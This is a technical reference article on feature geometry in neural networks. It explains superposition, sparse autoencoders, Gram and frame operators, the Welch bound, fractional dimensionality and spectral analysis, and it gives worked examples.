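# Global and pairwise analysis of feature geometry in neural networks

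## Features, superposition and the question of how features are arranged

Feature geometry is the study of how the things a neural network represents are positioned relative to one another inside it. When a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of m numbers, called the activation vector, which is a point in that layer's m-dimensional activation space. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain networks by analyzing their internal workings, describe these points in terms of features, which are properties of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French" or "there is a dog in the picture". In the simplest account, each feature has its own direction in activation space. Large networks appear to represent many more features than a layer has dimensions, so the directions have to overlap, and they can overlap in many ways.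 Researchers can study the arrangement by comparing features two at a time, or by describing the whole set through the subspaces that groups of features share and the shapes they form there.

### Features as directions

The idea that features are directions is older than current language models. In word embeddings, which assign a vector to each word, the vector for "king" minus the one for "man" plus the one for "woman" comes out near "queen", as if gender and royalty each had a direction. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, call a representation linear when the activation vector h is a weighted sum of this kind:

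h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₙwₙ

Here xᵢ is the strength of feature i on the current input (zero if the feature is absent) and wᵢ is its direction. A feature may be a complicated function of the input, but only the map from feature strengths to the activation vector has to be linear.

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that activations in trained networks have this form, at least approximately. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) distinguishes a weak version, in which some concepts are represented linearly, from a strong version, in which all of them are. Researchers have reported counterexamples to the strong version in some models.

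Whether a network fits the hypothesis also depends on which features one looks for. Researchers trained a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, on the moves of Othello games. Linear probes, which test for one direction per property, could not recover which squares held black pieces and which held white, and this counted against the hypothesis. Neel Nanda then found that the network, which plays both sides, represents each square as "my colour" or "opponent's colour", which a linear probe can recover. He describes this in a comment published with the paper by Elhage and colleagues.

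### Superposition and interference

A space of m dimensions has at most m mutually perpendicular directions. In superposition, a network represents n features in m dimensions, with n greater than m, so the features' directions cannot all be perpendicular to each other. Features whose directions overlap interfere, meaning that one affects the readout of the other.

A small example shows the size of the effect. Take two directions in the plane, w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0.6, 0.8). Both have length 1, and their inner product is 0.6. The simplest way to read a feature off an activation vector is to take the inner product of that vector with the feature's direction. Suppose feature 1 is active at strength 1 and feature 2 is absent. The activation vector is then (1, 0), and the readout for feature 1 is 1, as it should be, but the readout for feature 2 is 0.6. If feature 2 is in fact active at strength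 0.5, the vector is (1.3, 0.4) and the readouts are 1.3 and 1.1, both too high. (Two features in a plane did not need to overlap, of course. A third would have forced some pair of them to.)

Networks can tolerate overlap between features for two reasons, and Lawrence Chan (2024), in *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity*, finds some form of both in every account of superposition he knows. First, the number of almost perpendicular directions in a space grows exponentially with its number of dimensions, so in a high-dimensional space each overlap can be slight. Second, features are sparse, meaning that only a few are active on any one input, so few of these overlaps add up at once. The effect of overlap therefore depends largely on co-activation, which occurs when two or more features are active on the same input.

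Co-activation can also make interference helpful. If features 1 and 2 nearly always occur together, the extra 0.6 on the readout of feature 2 mostly pushes it in the right direction. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, found this effect, called constructive interference, in small networks trained on word occurrences, where "December" contributes to the reconstruction of "Christmas".

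Superposition differs from polysemanticity, in which one neuron responds to several unrelated concepts. A neuron is a single coordinate axis of the activation space. In an example from Shi and colleagues, rotating two perpendicular features by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, even though the features are still perpendicular and so do not overlap.

### The ReLU toy model

Most of the theory of feature arrangements, and many of the experiments, start from one very small network that Elhage and colleagues built to produce superposition on purpose. It takes a list x of n feature strengths, compresses it to m numbers by the linear map h = Wx, and tries to get the original list back:

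x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W is an m × n matrix whose columns are the feature directions w₁ to wₙ. The vector b holds one learned offset, or bias, per feature. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Training minimises the squared error between xᵢ and x′ᵢ, weighted by each feature's importance Iᵢ and summed over features and inputs. The researchers generate the inputs themselves, setting xᵢ to zero with probability S and otherwise to a random number between 0 and 1. They therefore know what the features are and can see the direction training has given each one, which nobody can do in a language model.

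For a single feature the equation becomes

x′ᵢ = ReLU(‖wᵢ‖²xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩xⱼ + bᵢ)

where ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩ is the inner product of two feature directions. The first term is the signal and the sum is the interference. On an input where feature i is absent, the ReLU removes interference completely if it is negative, and a negative bias lets it remove small positive interference as well. The bias has a cost. In the example of the two directions in the plane, a bias of −0.6 silences the false reading of feature 2, but it also cuts a true reading of 1 down to 0.4.

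Superposition depends on the ReLU. When Elhage and colleagues trained the same network without it, on features of unequal importance, the network represented the m most important features in perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. With the ReLU, the network did the same when the features were dense, but as they became sparser it began to store additional features in overlapping directions.

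Shi and colleagues work out the smallest case by hand. Two features share one dimension, with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1, and each is independently present (strength 1) with probability p. A ReLU decoder reads a positive activation as feature 1 and a negative one as feature 2. It fails only when both are present, because they cancel to zero, the same activation as an empty input. With p at 0.05, this happens on one input in 400, and the ReLU decoder accounts for about 95 per cent of the variance of each feature. The best linear decoder accounts for 50 per cent, however sparse the features are. Giving the whole dimension to feature 1 and always reading feature 2 as absent would give an expected squared error of 0.05, against 0.005 for the shared arrangement.

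Elhage and colleagues thought it was very unclear which of the toy model's properties would carry over to real networks.

### Sparse autoencoders

In a trained language model the features are unknown, and someone has to estimate them from the activations. The usual instrument is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list. It has two halves:

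z = σ(Uh + a)  (encoder)

ĥ = Vz + c  (decoder)

The encoder turns the activation vector h into a much longer vector z, the code, which holds the activation strength of each SAE feature on this input. U and a are learned, and σ is a ReLU or a similar function that sets most entries to zero. The decoder multiplies each strength by the matching column of V and adds up the results, plus a constant offset c, to give the reconstruction ĥ. The columns of V are the decoder directions, which together form the dictionary. An SAE goes from few numbers to many and back to few, roughly the reverse of the toy model.

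SAE training balances a small reconstruction error, ‖h − ĥ‖², against sparsity. Early designs enforced sparsity by penalizing the sum of the activation strengths, and some later ones by keeping only the largest few entries. An SAE can lower the penalty by shrinking every strength slightly, which makes the reconstruction worse. Any analysis that starts from the dictionary omits whatever part of h is missing from ĥ.

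Researchers choose the size of the dictionary before training, so it doesn't show how many features the network has. Shi and colleagues mention dictionaries of 16 million entries for GPT-4 and 34 million for Claude 3 Sonnet, though only about 12 million of the Claude entries were in use. They also report that SAEs whose decoder directions are constrained to stay close to their random starting positions score nearly as well as fully trained SAEs on several standard evaluations. A good score is therefore weak evidence that the directions reflect the network itself, which is a concern for studies of their geometry.

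### Why the placement of features needs explaining

Jake Mendel argued in 2024 that even if SAEs worked perfectly, a complete list of features, each accurately described, would not explain an activation space. He made this argument in *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, a post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research.

Mendel's proposed test for understanding an activation space is whether someone can explain it, in concepts they understand, well enough for a listener to build a space that works equally well. An SAE researcher might list the space's 100 million features, each with a short description in words, and explain that the activation vector on any input is a linear combination of the features relevant to it. The researcher might add that it does not matter where each feature goes, since any set of nearly perpendicular directions will do.

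The listener then builds a copy with the right features, active on the right inputs, but arranged incorrectly. Mendel claims that this copy contains much less of the relevant information than the original and that a model could make less use of it. If so, the explanation was incomplete because it left out how the features are arranged.

Handing over the decoder matrix as well would make the copy right, since the matrix lists the exact position of every feature. Mendel rejects this as breaking the rules, because nobody understands what the "giant inscrutable decoder matrix" contains. Anyone willing to accept it as an explanation might as well accept the network's raw weights, which would also reproduce the activation space.

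Mendel's evidence that position matters varies in strength. The clearest evidence is that the features for the days of the week lie on a circle, in order. He also points to maps made with UMAP, a method that plots high-dimensional points in two dimensions while keeping neighbours together as far as possible. If the descriptions had captured everything important, a map of the decoder directions should look random, and it does not. He takes feature splitting, in which a larger SAE replaces one feature of a smaller SAE with several narrower ones, as a sign that position follows meaning. He also suspects a streetlight effect, in which researchers found circles because a circle fits in two dimensions, where it is easy to see, and because earlier work on modular addition had taught them to look for circles. That is a good reason to expect more undiscovered structure, but it is hardly evidence of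 how much there is.

Mendel sees three ways in which the gap might close. In the most pessimistic, each structure, such as a circle or a tetrahedron, has its own explanation, and no general theory underlies them. He finds this plausible but thinks it is much too early to settle for it. Even without a general theory, a catalogue of the common kinds of structure would be worth having.

Alternatively, a general theory of where features are placed might supplement superposition. One would first give the dictionary, then describe the locations of its features in new terms. The closest he could find to such a theory was Anthropic's suggestion that features form a tree, with the broad features of a small dictionary as parents of the narrower ones in a larger dictionary. A tree gives some notion of distance between features, but it is hard to see how it would arrange them in a circle.

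Mendel assigns quite substantial probability to the last possibility, that a new theory replaces superposition altogether. He asks the reader to imagine a space in which every sentence is a point and distance is difference in meaning. Sentences about blue boats would lie close to sentences about other blue things and also to sentences about boats. A clustering method would find many clusters in this space, but they would be a consequence of how the space works and would not explain it. SAE training resembles clustering, so SAEs might succeed even on a network whose computation does not use a list of directions at all. In a footnote, Mendel concedes that this becomes less likely the better SAEs get, since any replacement theory has to explain their performance.

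### The rival view: correlations

The SAE researcher in Mendel's story could give a better answer than "position does not matter". The researcher could specify which features tend to occur together, and claim that these correlations determine all the structure that matters and that the rest of the arrangement is random.

Mendel gives this view little space. He is unsure whether a person can understand a large correlation matrix, which for 100 million features would have about five thousand trillion distinct entries. But even a matrix that large can follow a simple rule. For example, Prieto and colleagues later found that the names of the months co-occur in text in a cyclic pattern, and that small networks trained only on word occurrences place them on a circle. Correlations can evidently produce calendar order, which Mendel took to be structure beyond correlation.

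In a later review of the post, Adam Scherlis made a stronger case against superposition than Mendel did. On his reading of the hypothesis, feature directions overlap only because there isn't room for them all to be perpendicular, so the amount of overlap should be meaningless. Scherlis objects that it is in fact full of meaning. His reading is fair to the simplest form of the hypothesis but less fair to the work behind it, since Elhage and colleagues had already reported in 2022 that correlations between features strongly influence which ones overlap in the toy model.

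Knowing where an arrangement comes from does not establish whether the network uses it. Mendel notes that a dataset contains far more structure than any current model uses, and that a powerful enough method of analysis will find structure in the activations that the model cannot use. For example, correlations in the training text might produce a circle that is essential to a later computation, or one that plays no part in any later computation.

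### Pairs and wholes

In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) name two reasons why features share dimensions. Incidental interference occurs between unrelated features that the network has packed together to save space. For example, "marine biology" and "abstract algebra" almost never appear in the same text, so the network can use the same dimensions for both. Interpretability researchers would like to undo this packing. Structural interference occurs between features that share a subspace because they are related, such as the days of the week. Separating these features would destroy information about their relation.

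The two kinds of arrangement differ in their cause, and the angle between two feature directions is not enough to tell them apart. An inner product of −0.5, for example, is compatible with either kind. A regular shape is not enough either. Elhage and colleagues found triangles and opposite pairs in toy models whose features were independent and interchangeable, so those shapes could not have reflected any relation between the features.

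An illustration from Ivanov and colleagues also shows how pairwise and global analysis differ. Five features lie in a three-dimensional space. "Rock", "paper" and "scissors" form an equilateral triangle in a horizontal plane, and "heads" and "tails" point up and down the vertical axis. A pairwise statement concerns two features. For example, the inner product of rock and paper is −0.5, that of heads and tails is −1, and that of rock and heads is 0. A global statement concerns the whole set. Rock, paper and scissors share a plane, heads and tails share a line, and the plane and line are perpendicular, so the coin features do not interfere with the hand-game features. Permuting rock, paper and scissors also leaves the figure unchanged. The inner product of rock and paper does not capture this structure, because it would still be −0.5 if scissors pointed in a different direction.

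Current feature extraction methods would return five separate vectors here, and Ivanov and colleagues say that this loses the geometry. Strictly speaking, the geometry is still present in the vectors' ten pairwise inner products. In a table ordered rock, paper, scissors, heads, tails, these form two visible blocks, one for each game. Shuffling the labels hides the blocks, although the vectors haven't changed. Ivanov and colleagues therefore use the frame operator, a matrix that stays the same under any shuffling. It is the sum of the outer products of each feature vector with itself.

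## Theory: what comparisons between pairs of features record

The ten inner products in the hand-game and coin example, together with each vector's inner product with itself, make up a Gram matrix. Most pairwise measures of feature geometry are either an entry of such a matrix or a summary of many entries, so it helps to know how much the whole matrix contains and how much each summary leaves out. Worked examples without a cited source are this reference's own calculations.

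### Cosines and the Gram matrix

The cosine similarity of two features is their inner product divided by both lengths:

cos(wᵢ, wⱼ) = ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩ / (‖wᵢ‖ ‖wⱼ‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors with the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. It ignores length, which in the toy model shows how fully the network represents a feature.

The Gram matrix G = WᵀW has the inner product ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩ in row i and column j, so its diagonal contains the squared lengths of the feature vectors. The toy model's output is ReLU(Gx + b), so row i of G gives how much each feature, when active, adds to the readout of feature i. This holds only because the toy model reads each feature with the same vector that stores it. Shi and colleagues point out that in a network with separate readout vectors rᵢ, the interference is ⟨rᵢ, wⱼ⟩, which can be small even when ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩ is large.

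### Mutual coherence and the Welch bound

Mutual coherence, written μ, is the largest absolute cosine between two different features. Elhage and colleagues contrast it with the sum of all squared overlaps, which is the interference term in the version of their toy model without a ReLU. Both measures summarise the same overlaps, but coherence depends only on the largest one.

Neither measure can reach zero once there are more features than dimensions. Suppose all n vectors have length 1. The diagonal of G then adds up to n, and so do its eigenvalues. At most m of the eigenvalues are nonzero, since the vectors lie in m dimensions, and the squares of m numbers with a fixed total are smallest when the numbers are equal. The squared eigenvalues therefore add up to at least n²/m. This is also the sum of the squares of all the entries of G, so removing the n ones on the diagonal leaves

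Σᵢ≠ⱼ ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩² ≥ n(n − m)/m

Dividing by the n(n − 1) off-diagonal entries gives a minimum for the average squared cosine. The largest cosine cannot be smaller than the root of that average, so

μ ≥ √((n − m) / (m(n − 1)))

This is the Welch bound. The sum of squares reaches its minimum exactly when the vectors form a tight frame, meaning their frame operator is a multiple of the identity. For μ to reach the bound, all the cosines must also have the same absolute value. An equilateral triangle in a plane meets both conditions, with every cosine at −0.5. A regular pentagon is a tight frame, but its largest absolute cosine is 0.81, above the Welch bound of 0.61.

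If at most k features are active and none is stronger than 1, coherence guarantees that the interference on any readout is at most kμ. By the Welch bound, keeping kμ below a tolerance ε requires a width of order k²/ε² when n is at least 2m. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, showed that a better argument would not reduce this width much as long as the readout is linear. For a fixed tolerance, and over the range of k that their lower bound covers, the width has to grow almost with the square of k, even when the readout vectors can differ from the feature vectors. It needs to grow only with the logarithm of n, so a layer can still hold exponentially many features. Nonlinear decoders that search for a sparse set of active features can work with a width roughly proportional to k.

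### Fractional dimensionality and capacity

Coherence describes a whole set of features by its worst pair. To measure how much room a single feature has, Elhage and colleagues defined its fractional dimensionality, which in terms of the Gram matrix is

Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩²

The sum includes feature i itself, so for vectors of length 1, Dᵢ = 1/(1 + S), where S is the sum of the feature's squared overlaps with all the others. Dᵢ is 1 for a feature perpendicular to every other feature, 2/3 for a corner of an equilateral triangle, 1/2 for a member of an opposite pair and 2/5 for a corner of a regular pentagon. It is counted as 0 for a feature that the network leaves out. Ivanov and colleagues show that Dᵢ can also be written in spectral form, using the frame operator.

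*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) calls the same quantity capacity. Elhage and colleagues had noticed that the Dᵢ seem to add up to m when the features are packed efficiently, and Scherlis and colleagues proved that the total can never exceed m. One proof uses the projection P onto the span of the columns of G. Column i of G lies in that span, so its i-th entry Gᵢᵢ is its inner product with column i of P, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives Dᵢ ≤ Pᵢᵢ. The Pᵢᵢ add up to the rank of P, which equals the rank of W and so is at most m.

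Pᵢᵢ is also an alternative definition of capacity. Scherlis and colleagues describe it as the capacity measured after stretching the activation space until the feature vectors spread equally in all directions. Capacities defined this way add up to the rank of W for every arrangement of the features. The two definitions agree when the Dᵢ add up to m.

If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the capacity Dᵢ is also the squared correlation between a feature's true strength and its readout ⟨wᵢ, h⟩, which is the share of the feature's variance that this readout explains. Scherlis and colleagues suspected, without having checked the algebra, that the alternative definition gives the share explained by the best linear readout. The formula for that readout in the survey by Shi and colleagues implies that this is correct.

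Total capacity is limited, and Scherlis and colleagues treat training as dividing it among features. At the optimum, capacity has the same marginal value for every feature that shares dimensions, so moving a little from one to another would not reduce the loss. A feature for which the marginal value is higher than this even at full capacity gets a dimension to itself, and one for which it is lower even at zero capacity gets nothing. They worked this out for a small network with quadratic activations and independent features. In that network, the expected loss depends only on the features' lengths and capacities, so the individual overlaps add no further information about it. In a ReLU network, lengths and capacities are not enough, because the loss also depends on the signs of the overlaps, which Dᵢ does not include.

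### When every pair looks harmless

A layer with 4,096 dimensions might have 65,536 features, sixteen per dimension, whose vectors have length 1 and random directions. The cosine between two of these vectors is zero on average, with a standard deviation of 1/√4,096, or about 0.016. The Welch bound for this many vectors and dimensions is about 0.015, so the typical overlap is close to the smallest that any arrangement could achieve. Even the largest cosine among the two billion pairs would be only about 0.1, so checking the pairs one at a time would reveal no problem.

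Each feature, however, overlaps with 65,535 others. The squared overlaps average 1/4,096, so they add up to about 16 for each feature. Dᵢ is therefore about 1/17. If every feature were active at strength 1 with a random sign, the noise on each readout would have a standard deviation of 4, compared with a signal of 1.

If features are sparse, with only about 50 active at once, the standard deviation of the noise falls to √(50/4,096), or about 0.11. A decoder could then count a feature as present whenever its readout is above 0.5. It would almost never miss an active feature of strength 1, and across all 65,536 features it would make roughly one false detection in every five inputs.

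Dᵢ is 1/17 in both cases, since it depends only on the vectors, and it is still the squared correlation between the feature and its linear readout. A feature active on one input in 1,300 contributes very little variance, and the small noise on every input outweighs it, so a linear readout explains only about 6 per cent of the feature's variance, however sparse the features are. Benefiting from sparsity requires a nonlinear step, such as the threshold. A low Dᵢ is therefore poor evidence that a network cannot recover a feature.

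The figure of 0.11 also assumes that co-activation is independent of direction. If the 50 active features were those with the largest positive overlaps with feature i, the interference would be about 2.7. The coherence guarantee must cover cases like this, so here it only limits interference to below about 5. The Gram matrix does not show which case applies, because it contains no information about co-activation.

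### What the complete Gram matrix determines

The complete Gram matrix G determines the arrangement of the vectors up to a rotation or reflection of the whole space, although a single entry reveals little. Suppose two sets of vectors, W and W′, have the same G. The squared length of any weighted sum c₁w₁ + … + cₙwₙ is cᵀGc, so the same weighted sum has the same length in both sets. In particular, a sum that is zero in one set is zero in the other, so replacing each wᵢ by w′ᵢ defines a consistent linear map. This map preserves every length, so it is a rotation, a reflection or a combination of the two. One can also rebuild the vectors directly from the eigendecomposition G = UΛUᵀ, since the columns of Λ^½Uᵀ have exactly the inner products in G.

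For example, the feature vectors for rock, paper and scissors have length 1 and pairwise inner products of −0.5. The squared length of their sum is 3 + 6 × (−0.5) = 0, so the three vectors cancel out and must lie in a plane. Pairwise inner products therefore establish a fact about all three vectors together. Shi and colleagues point out that an input with all three features equally active produces the same activation vector as an input with none, so no decoder can tell the two apart. The three directions are as far apart as three directions in a plane can be, so good separation between pairs doesn't guarantee that a network can decode their sums.

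A global method therefore adds no information about the linear arrangement beyond what is already in G, but it can make the structure readable. In the example with 65,536 features, G has 4.3 billion entries, sixteen times as many as W, which is too many for anyone to find a shared plane by reading through them.

G does not determine how the features are rotated, but this does not always matter. Elhage and colleagues note that rotating a word embedding does not change the model if the weights that follow undo the rotation. In a layer that applies a ReLU to each neuron, the rotation matters because the ReLU acts along the neuron axes, and G does not show whether the features line up with them.

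### What the usual summaries leave out

The complete matrix of a large dictionary is too big to read, so researchers work with summaries, which lose information. The average cosine loses nearly all of it. Over the ten pairs in the hand-game and coin example, the cosines average −0.25. They also average −0.25 for a regular pentagon, which lies in a plane and has no two perpendicular features. The entries of G add up to the squared length of the sum of all the vectors, so any five unit vectors that sum to zero have this average.

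Another common summary is a graph that links two features when their cosine exceeds a cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.2, the graph of the 65,536 random features would have no links, just as if the features were perpendicular. Each overlap is below the cutoff, even though the squared overlaps add up to 16 per feature.

Lists of nearest neighbours record the order of the features but not the distances between them. If the twelve months lie on a circle, each month's two nearest neighbours are the months before and after it. The lists would be the same if the circle were stretched a little or bent gently into a third dimension.

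Fractional dimensionality is also a summary, so different arrangements of features can have the same D. Four unit vectors in a plane that point up, down, left and right each have a D of 1/2, because each has one opposite and is perpendicular to the other two. Four unit vectors at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees also each have a D of 1/2, because each is perpendicular to one other and has a cosine of 0.71 or −0.71 with the remaining two. The two arrangements behave differently in the toy model. When a single feature is active, all the interference in the first arrangement is negative, so the ReLU removes it, but some of the interference in the second is positive. Scherlis and colleagues note that a set of capacities does not uniquely determine the weights.

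### A relation that no pair shows

Some relations between features are missing even from complete pairwise data. Suppose features A and B are each present on half of all inputs, independently of each other, and feature C is present when exactly one of them is (their exclusive-or). Each pair of features then occurs together on a quarter of inputs, as would be expected if all three were independent. But any two of the features determine the third, so only four of the eight possible combinations occur.

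This can affect whether a network loses information. Suppose it stores A, B and C as unit vectors 120 degrees apart in a plane. If the features were unrelated, one input in eight would contain all three and produce the same activation vector as an input with none. Under the exclusive-or rule, the three never occur together, and the four possible combinations produce four different activation vectors. Doubling each readout and applying a ReLU then recovers every feature exactly. The angles and the pairwise statistics are the same in both cases.

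A global description can miss the exclusive-or too. The eigenvalues and eigenvectors of G, or of the covariance matrix of the feature strengths, don't show it because they are computed from pairwise quantities. Detecting it requires a statistic that involves all three features at once.

The relation is completely hidden only because A and B are each present on half of the inputs. If each were present on 5 per cent of inputs, A and C would occur together ten times as often as chance predicts, so pairwise co-activation would reveal a link, though not the exact rule. Features in language models are thought to be sparse, so completely hidden relations between them are probably rare.

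### From cosines to distances along a curve

One can also take cosines between the representations of different values of a single concept, such as the years of a century. Researchers often find that these representations lie on a manifold, a curved shape such as an arc or a loop. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) worked out when the cosines between these representations encode distances between the values.

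They treat a concept as a set of values with a distance between them, for example hues on a colour wheel. Each value z has a representation φ(z), a vector of length 1. Their first assumption is that φ is continuous and gives different values different vectors. The manifold then has the same topology as the concept, so a cycle of values becomes a loop. The second assumption concerns values that are close together, for which the cosine must depend only on the distance d between them:

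cos(φ(z), φ(z′)) = g(d²)

Here g is a smooth function that decreases at zero. Nobody needs to know anything else about it.

Under these assumptions, Modell and colleagues prove that the length of any path along the manifold equals the length of the matching path through the values, multiplied by the constant √(−2g′(0)). The proof divides the path into short steps. The squared straight-line distance between two unit vectors is 2 − 2cos, and when their values are a small distance d apart, the cosine is close to 1 + g′(0)d², so the straight-line distance is close to √(−2g′(0)) times d. As the steps get shorter, the total error in the sum of these distances goes to zero.

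On a circle of radius 1, opposite points are 2 apart in a straight line but π apart along the circle. Many short straight steps around the circle add up to about π. The cosine between distant values can therefore be misleading, but adding up the distances between close pairs along the way still gives the distance along the circle.

Modell and colleagues tested this on colours and calendar dates in an OpenAI text-embedding model, and on the years 1900 to 1999 in the 2019 language model GPT-2 small. For the years, they used an SAE to isolate the relevant part of the activations. They linked each point to its nearest neighbours, estimated distance along the manifold as the length of the shortest path through these links, and compared it with a distance they had proposed for the concept.

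The years came out in almost perfect order, with a rank correlation above 0.99, but recent years lay further apart than earlier ones. The researchers then measured each year by the logarithm of its distance from 2019, the year of GPT-2's release, and the correlation between the two sets of distances reached 0.99. On this scale, one year in the late 1990s takes up almost six times as much of the curve as one year around 1900. The researchers chose the logarithmic scale after the plain scale had failed on the same data, so it still needs a test on other data. For dates, the correlation with distance around the yearly cycle was 0.97, but the direct cosines between distant dates did not fit. The researchers call the match for colours only weakly plausible.

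For the text embeddings, the match appeared only after the researchers reduced the vectors from 3,072 dimensions to the few along which the embeddings vary most. They doubt that the discarded dimensions are mostly noise, because those dimensions often show clear structure of their own. Their best explanation is that similarity in the model depends on more than position on a colour wheel or calendar. A raw cosine between two full embeddings would then mix distance on the wheel with everything else that affects similarity.

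Flat plots can hide some of the shape. In the language model Mistral 7B, the days of the week and the months look like circles in two dimensions, but in three dimensions the loops bend out of the plane. Modell and colleagues suggest that bending through more dimensions is useful because it lets a linear map read off z², z³ and other functions of the value z. A simple arc would be enough if the network only had to read off z itself. They did not test whether networks use the curves this way.

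The method is also sensitive to noise. One false link between distant parts of a curve creates a shortcut that can ruin the estimated distances, and Modell and colleagues often had to remove such links by hand. Researchers must propose the right distance in advance, and it is hard to know what to propose for a concept such as emotion.

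## Theory: describing the whole set through its spectrum

The complete Gram matrix determines the linear arrangement of a set of features, but a table with billions of entries is too large to read. In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov and colleagues use a smaller matrix, the frame operator, and describe the features through its eigenvectors. An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches or shrinks without turning, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. All the eigenvectors with the same eigenvalue make up an eigenspace, and the list of eigenvalues is the spectrum.

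### The frame operator

The frame operator is

F = WWᵀ = w₁w₁ᵀ + w₂w₂ᵀ + … + wₙwₙᵀ

F has one row and one column for each of the m dimensions of the activation space, whereas G = WᵀW has one row and one column for each feature. For 65,536 features in 4,096 dimensions, F has about 8.4 million distinct entries and G has about 2.1 billion.

For a unit vector v, vᵀFv is the sum of the squared inner products of v with the features, so it measures how crowded that direction is. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue points along the most crowded direction. The eigenvalues add up to the sum of the features' squared lengths, which is n if every feature has length 1.

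Renumbering the features rearranges G but only reorders the terms in this sum, so F stays the same. Rotating the activation space rotates the eigenvectors of F and leaves G unchanged.

The two matrices have the same nonzero eigenvalues. Suppose Gu = λu with λ above zero. Here u is a list of n weights, one per feature, and Wu is the matching weighted sum of feature vectors. Then

F(Wu) = WWᵀWu = W(Gu) = λWu

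so Wu is an eigenvector of F with the same eigenvalue. It cannot be zero, because its squared length is uᵀGu = λ‖u‖². The same argument with Wᵀ in place of W leads back from F to G. With more features than dimensions, G has more eigenvalues than F, and the surplus ones are all zero. Each zero eigenvalue of G belongs to a set of weights for which the feature vectors cancel out.

### The spectral measure of a feature

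To locate a single feature within this description, Ivanov and colleagues project it onto each eigenspace of F. Let Pₑ be the projection onto the eigenspace with eigenvalue λₑ. The spectral measure of feature i is the set of shares

pᵢₑ = ‖Pₑwᵢ‖² / ‖wᵢ‖²

The eigenspaces are perpendicular, so by Pythagoras's theorem the shares add up to 1. A feature is localized if it lies entirely in one eigenspace, and delocalized if its length is spread over many.

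The average eigenvalue under this measure, Σₑ pᵢₑλₑ, equals wᵢᵀFwᵢ/‖wᵢ‖², which is the crowding along the feature's own direction. And wᵢᵀFwᵢ is the sum of the squared inner products of feature i with every feature, the denominator in the definition of fractional dimensionality. Therefore

Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖² / Σₑ pᵢₑλₑ

A feature has little room to itself if its vector is short or if it lies in a crowded part of the space.

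For example, the frame operator of the directions w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0.6, 0.8) has eigenvalues of 1.6 along w₁ + w₂ and 0.4 along w₁ − w₂. Both features are delocalized, since each has 80 per cent of its squared length along w₁ + w₂ and 20 per cent along w₁ − w₂. The average eigenvalue for each feature is therefore 0.8 × 1.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 1.36. Each Dᵢ is 1/1.36, or about 0.74, and the two add up to about 1.47, which is less than the plane's two dimensions.

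### The hand game and the coin

The five features of the hand-game and coin example can have these coordinates:

- rock: (1, 0, 0)
- paper: (−1/2, √3/2, 0)
- scissors: (−1/2, −√3/2, 0)
- heads: (0, 0, 1)
- tails: (0, 0, −1)

The outer product of rock with itself has a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere. Paper and scissors each contribute 1/4 and 3/4 to the first two diagonal entries. Their off-diagonal contributions are −√3/4 and √3/4, which cancel. Heads and tails each add 1 to the last diagonal entry. The sum is

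F = diag(3/2, 3/2, 2)

The horizontal plane is the eigenspace with eigenvalue 3/2, and the vertical axis is the eigenspace with eigenvalue 2. Rock, paper and scissors lie entirely in the plane, so each has a Dᵢ of 1/(3/2) = 2/3. Heads and tails lie entirely on the axis, so each has a Dᵢ of 1/2. The Dᵢ values sum to 3 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/2 = 3, the number of dimensions.

G has eigenvalues 3/2, 3/2, 2, 0 and 0. The eigenvectors for the two zero eigenvalues are (1, 1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1, 1), because the three hand-game vectors sum to zero and so do the two coin vectors.

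Suppose the five vectors are listed in the order rock, tails, scissors, heads, paper. The Gram matrix no longer shows blocks, but we can still sort the vectors into their two groups without comparing any pair of features. Multiplying by F stretches each hand-game vector by 3/2 and each coin vector by 2.

The sorting works only because the eigenvalues 3/2 and 2 differ. If the network represented heads and tails a little more weakly, with a squared length of 3/4 each, the vertical entry of F would also be 3/2. The whole space would then be one eigenspace, and all five features would have the same spectral measure, even though the two games would still be perpendicular and every Dᵢ would be unchanged.

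### Why full capacity puts each feature in one eigenspace

Ivanov and colleagues' main theorem is that when capacity is saturated, meaning that the fractional dimensionalities add up to the rank of W, each feature lies in a single eigenspace of F.

The proof compares Dᵢ with the alternative definition of capacity from Scherlis and colleagues, which statisticians call leverage. The leverages, written ℓᵢ here, add up to the rank of W for any arrangement, and no Dᵢ can exceed its ℓᵢ. In terms of the spectral measure, Dᵢ is the feature's squared length divided by the average of λ, and ℓᵢ is the squared length multiplied by the average of 1/λ. So

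Dᵢ / ℓᵢ = 1 / (average of λ × average of 1/λ)

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product of those two averages is at least 1, and it equals 1 only if λ takes a single value. If the Dᵢ sum to the rank, they have the same sum as the leverages, so no Dᵢ can be less than the corresponding leverage. Each feature's spectral measure therefore contains only one eigenvalue, so Fwᵢ = λwᵢ.

In the example of the two overlapping directions, the average of 1/λ is 0.8/1.6 + 0.2/0.4 = 1. Each feature has a leverage of 1 but a Dᵢ of 0.74. The two values differ because each feature's length is spread over two eigenvalues.

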